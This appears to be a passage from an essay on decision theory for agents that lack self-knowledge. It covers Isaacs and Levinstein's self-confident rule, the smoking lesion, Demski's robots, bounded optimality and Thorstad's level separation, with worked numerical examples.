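I. J. Good's 1967 theorem supports the self-confident theory. People usually take it to mean that free information never makes an agent's choices worse on average. Its proof only compares choices made with two sets of probabilities, so it also applies to an agent who uses the information without learning it. The theorem assumes that the agent's acts neither influence the state of the world nor provide evidence about it. Isaacs and Levinstein think that their rule is better even when this assumption fails, because probabilities that take more truths into account are more accurate.

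They imagine someone building a robot, Hal, who will never be certain of his own beliefs. The builder cannot give Hal self-knowledge, but she can provide many of its benefits by giving him a self-confident decision rule.

The obvious objection is that an agent cannot follow a rule if she can't see when it applies. The philosopher Frank Jackson holds that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind in some way. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their rule can look insane to the agent following it. For example, a self-confident agent would bet her life against a nickel that she is in the exact decision situation she is actually in, even though she would probably expect to die.

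Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories have the same fault. Suppose a woman thinks it will probably rain but has no idea how confident she is. Under the standard theory, she should accept an even-odds bet on rain, but she cannot tell that she should. They use "following" a theory to mean only doing what it prescribes, for whatever reason.

This reply shows that no theory can always guide agents from their own perspective, but not that all theories are equally bad at it. The woman who bets on rain is at least acting in line with her opinion, even if she can't put a number on it, whereas the woman who bets her life for a nickel is acting against hers. This difference hardly matters for Hal, whose builder can build the rule into him, but it is hard to see how a person could set out to follow that rule.

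An agent can also be wrong about her options. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a man who bends down to pick up $100 from the pavement, but his back gives out before he gets the money, and he spends three days in hospital. He thought picking it up was an option, but it never was. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, holds that a description of the agent's options should contain nothing she is unsure of. This would rule out "pick up the money", though perhaps not "try to pick it up". But he finds that this requirement often conflicts with the need to distinguish all the available acts. Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that any list of ordinary acts would satisfy it, since a person can be unsure whether she can even press a button.

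A self-confident theory would help the walker less than it helps Jane. His later choice at the door of the bar is not one of his present beliefs, wants or options, so the theory gives him no special information about it. He may already know that he is 95% sure of walking past. The theory would help him if his present state were evidence of whether he will lapse. Suppose he craves a drink without noticing it, and believes that men with such a craving walk past only 60% of the time. Under a self-confident theory, he should take the long way because of the craving.

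### An urge that carries news

The walker's craving would matter because of what it indicates. The urge to smoke matters for the same reason in a problem philosophers use to compare evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence, with causal decision theory. In the version in *Smoking Lesion*, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. A woman who would enjoy smoking, whether or not she gets cancer, has to decide whether to smoke.

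Suppose smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer −100, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Suppose also that 80% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20% of non-smokers. If she reasons evidentially, she values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining at −20, so she abstains. A causal reasoner would point out that she either has the lesion or doesn't, and smoking makes her better off by 10 either way.

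According to the *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory, she would smoke too if she knew whether she wanted to. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* explains that cancer is correlated with wanting to smoke, and she can notice whether she wants to before she decides. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge, and that 90% of people with the urge have the lesion, compared with 10% of people without the urge. Once she knows whether she has the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

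| What she knows about her urge | Smoking looks worth | Abstaining looks worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −70 | −20 |
| She has it | −80 | −90 |
| She doesn't have it | 0 | −10 |

She should therefore smoke whether or not she detects the urge. If she can't detect it, she abstains and loses 10 without changing her risk of cancer. An onlooker might conclude that she dislikes smoking or thinks it is harmful.

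The defence works only if she can notice every way the lesion affects her choice. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not notice that the position of the stockings affected their choices, so we cannot assume that she can.

Isaacs and Levinstein's rule can replace the tickle defence for someone who can't feel the tickle. They describe a smoker, Susan, who doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is confident that one of these preferences goes with the lesion, but isn't sure which one she thinks it is. If she is offered a Camel, accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels, which she in fact believes to be the dangerous preference, so under ordinary evidential decision theory she should refuse. But she can't work this out, because she doesn't know what she believes. The self-confident version takes her preference as given, whatever it is, so accepting the Camel is no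 longer evidence about it. She can see that this holds for either preference and conclude that she should smoke, without finding out which one she has.

### Robots that do not know what they want

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post by Abram Demski, argues that the original smoking lesion problem contradicts itself. The problem assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if everyone reasons evidentially and therefore abstains, the lesion does not make anyone smoke, and smoking is not evidence of the lesion.

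To repair the problem, Demski describes robots that don't know what they want. One part of each robot holds its beliefs about the world, which do not include its utility function. Another part combines those beliefs with the utility function to choose an act. The utility function therefore affects the robot's choices in the normal way, but the robot can learn about it only from what it does. The robot cannot observe its own calculations, so it has no tickle to notice.

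Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1 because of the expense. All the robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke.

Suppose the robots reason evidentially but occasionally act at random, so that those that don't like smoking still smoke 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers also smoked 1% of the time, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and they would all choose to smoke. If they all smoked, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover, so smoking would look like a sign of almost certain destruction and they would want to stop. The two options balance when smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time, according to a commenter's formula. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. To a smoke-lover,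 smoking looks worth 10 − 60 = −50, about the same as abstaining. It therefore abstains more than 98% of the time, even though abstaining does not stop the hunter from destroying it.

Causal reasoners who loved smoking would smoke. An agent that could take every input to its own decision into account would get the same answer from causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that can't do this, and reasons evidentially, treats its choice as evidence about the missing inputs. Causal reasoning prevents this, and Demski suggests that this may be what causal decision theory is good for.

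But another commenter reversed the payoffs and made causal reasoning look worse. In a retelling of that example, a magic sword is worth 10 to a good person but makes an evil person who takes it itch for life, which everyone values at −100. People do not know whether they are good or evil, and half of them are evil. By a good person's values, taking the sword is worth 10 if the taker is good and −90 if the taker is evil. By an evil person's values, there is nothing to gain from taking it in either case.

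- A good causal reasoner values taking the sword at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so she leaves it.
- A good evidential reasoner knows that evil people never take the sword. Taking it would therefore show that she is good, so she values taking it at 10 and takes it.

The commenter who told the story still thinks she should leave the sword, because she is probably no more likely than anyone else to be good. If thinking about the sword gave her a warm feeling, that would be a reason to take it. However, the evidential reasoner is right that only good people take the sword, and she gains 10 by acting on this.

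The commenter who reversed the payoffs argues that the calculation is at fault, because a smoke-loving robot counts smoking as worth 10 even in the case where it doesn't like smoking. If it used the preferences it would have in each case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50. Both kinds of robot would get these figures, so they would all smoke, and their choices would reveal nothing about which kind they are. But the robots that don't like smoking would then lose 1 by doing something they don't want to do.

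A self-confident theory avoids all these losses. It takes each robot's wants as given, so smoke-lovers smoke and the others abstain. It also leads good people to take the sword and evil people to leave it. In Demski's robots, the part that chooses already has access to the utility function, so a designer could easily build in such a theory. Demski admits that keeping the rest of the robot ignorant is a bad design, and says the answer may be to remove the ignorance rather than adopt causal decision theory. He still thinks the design is a fair extrapolation of current AI systems, and not a particularly bad model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. But knowing oneself does not guarantee a good choice, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

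### Judging the program

So far, the question has been which act is best for an agent that doesn't fully know itself. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that designers should be looking for the best program instead, because a program is what they control. They compare four standards:

| Standard | What it asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best act at every moment | Thinking takes time, so no real agent can meet it outside trivial environments |
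| Calculative rationality | Eventually, the act that was best when the agent began to think | A chess program may need 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it |
| Metalevel rationality | The best sequence of thoughts before each act | Choosing what to think about also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | Somebody has to find that program |

A bounded-optimal program is one that earns the highest average utility, across the environments a machine may face, of all the programs the machine can run. The machine can therefore always meet this standard. For example, an ordinary computer with eight megabytes of memory has at least one best program for tournament chess, although Russell and Subramanian could not say what it is.

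Their worked examples are machines such as a mail sorter, which has to read an address and send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. In one calculation, a machine has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds. The slowest procedure meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its average value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure meets it half the time, for an average of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. A program that uses only this procedure is therefore bounded-optimal. If the deadline comes at eight seconds, the program gives an answer worth 0.5, although the machine had time for one worth 0.7.

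*The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, a forum post, makes this point more generally. The best policy for an agent with unlimited computing power takes the best act in every situation, but a limited agent may be unable to run any such policy. The post's example uses SHA-3, a method for scrambling data that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The agent sees the scrambled form of a random 512-bit string and has to guess how many times the letter "e" appears in the original, written in a notation with sixteen symbols. (The post gives the expected number as 32, but 512 bits make only 128 symbols, so it should be 8.) The original in the example contains 10, so guessing 10 would have been the better act, but always guessing 8 is probably close to the best policy any real agent could run.

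A commenter objected that several strings might have the same scrambled form, so there may be no single original to ask about. A method that gives every string its own scrambled form would avoid this problem. The post concludes that the term "boundedly rational" can apply to a whole policy but not to an individual act.

This kind of standard judges a false self-model by how well the whole program containing it performs. In an invented example, a delivery robot runs 100 errands a day. If it allows for its own slips when it plans, the extra computing delays it and loses 0.5 points per errand, or 50 a day. If it ignores slips, it loses nothing on 99 of the errands and an average of 20 points on the one that passes a cliff. If these are the only two programs the robot can run, the better one assumes that the robot never slips. That program has a false self-model and will sometimes lead the robot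 over the cliff, but a correct self-model would lose more points through delay than it saved by preventing falls.

If we judge programs, the absent-minded driver's original plan is better than his second thoughts at the exit. But this standard gives an agent little help in finding a plan, since the agent can't compare itself with every program its machine could run. Demski has called for norms that limited agents can both fully satisfy and use to improve, because an agent that copies part of an ideal policy may end up worse off than before. The woman with the bottle of wine, for example, did worse when she could predict her own impatience but not overcome it.

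### Deciding how to decide

An agent that wants to improve has to decide how much effort to spend on improving. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount, but thinking about it takes effort, so she might first choose a method for picking one. Choosing a method also takes effort, so she might first choose how to do that, and so on. This *regress problem* makes it unclear which decision a limited agent faces. Some theorists say she faces the limit of this infinite series of decisions. Thorstad doubts that this limit has much to do with the decisions limited people make.

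He answers that she faces several separate decisions, such as how much to save and how long to think about it, each with its own best answer. The series usually stops after a few levels, because people can't deliberately control their thinking beyond that. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer choose the program in advance. But the designer also has limited time and has to decide how long to search for a better program.

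A false self-model can distort the decision about whether to check it. Suppose the walker could keep a record of his evenings. He thinks there is a 90% chance that he walks past the bar 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that he does so only 60% of the time. If the lower figure is right, he would learn this from the record, take the long way and save 2.8 an evening. He therefore values the record at 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 an evening. The lower figure is in fact right, so the record is worth 2.8. If keeping it took 0.5 worth of trouble an evening, he would sensibly refuse, given his estimate, and would never find out that he was wrong.

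Did the walker act rationally if he had good reason not to check? The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, it is rational to be irrational. Thorstad calls this the problem of *rational irrationality* and considers three ways of avoiding the paradox.

One answer, Herbert Simon's, is that an act is rational if it comes from a rational way of deciding. Thorstad objects that this excuses too much. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. They seem to sense a risk of error, since people take longer over such questions than over similar ones without a trap, and feel less sure of their answers. It may be sensible not to check every quick answer, because checking takes effort and quick answers are usually right.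 But if someone bet on 10 cents, the bet would be rational on Simon's view. Thorstad thinks that she managed her thinking rationally but thought and acted irrationally.

Another way is to require only that an act be good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote imagines a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more without delay or risk. A "good enough" standard allows this. Thorstad sees no reason to turn down the extra money, since she could give it to charity if she didn't want it. He also points out that people often take back such choices when they see their mistake, which would be odd if the choices had been rational.

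Thorstad's own view, *level separation*, is that we should judge the act, the deliberation behind it and the decision to deliberate in that way separately, each by whether it was the best available. The time and effort spent thinking count when we judge the deliberation but not when we judge the act.

### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the main standards to Jane, who is unsure what she believes now, and to the walker, who is wrong about what he will do later.

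| Standard | Jane's bet on her own credence | The walker's short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, using the agent's own beliefs | She should take it | He should take it |
| Self-confident theory | She should refuse it | He should take it, unless his present state gives the lapse away |
| Bounded optimality | The best program refuses such bets if it can recognise them cheaply | The best program goes the long way if it can learn about the lapses cheaply |
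| Level separation | Judges the bet separately from the thinking behind it | Judges the route separately from his decision not to keep a record |

If the effort of recognising bets like Jane's outweighed the losses from taking them, the best program would take them. Isaacs and Levinstein would still say that she was wrong to take the bet, while the forum post would imply only that her policy was good.

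Level separation doesn't settle whether the walker's route was rational until we decide which probabilities to use. By his own figure of 0.95, the short cut was the best choice, and the fault lies in his belief or in how he formed it. If he remembers going into the bar on 40 evenings out of 100, his evidence supports a figure of 0.6, which makes the short cut the wrong choice. The guess about the letter "e" raises the same question. Eight is the best guess for someone who can't reverse the scrambling, but the scrambled string contains enough information to support a guess of ten for someone who could. It seems fair to hold the walker to 0.6, since he only needs to count his evenings, and to excuse the guesser, since nobody could do the calculation.

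Whether we judge a person's choice or how she divided her attention can also affect how we treat her. Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because work and bills take up all her attention, and whose family then loses its home. Borrowing that much was a bad choice, but attending to the most urgent problems may have been the best she could do. Suppose people may fairly lose their homes only through their own irrational choices. Then she has no claim to help if we judge the loan, but leaving her without a home is unfair if we judge how she divided her attention.
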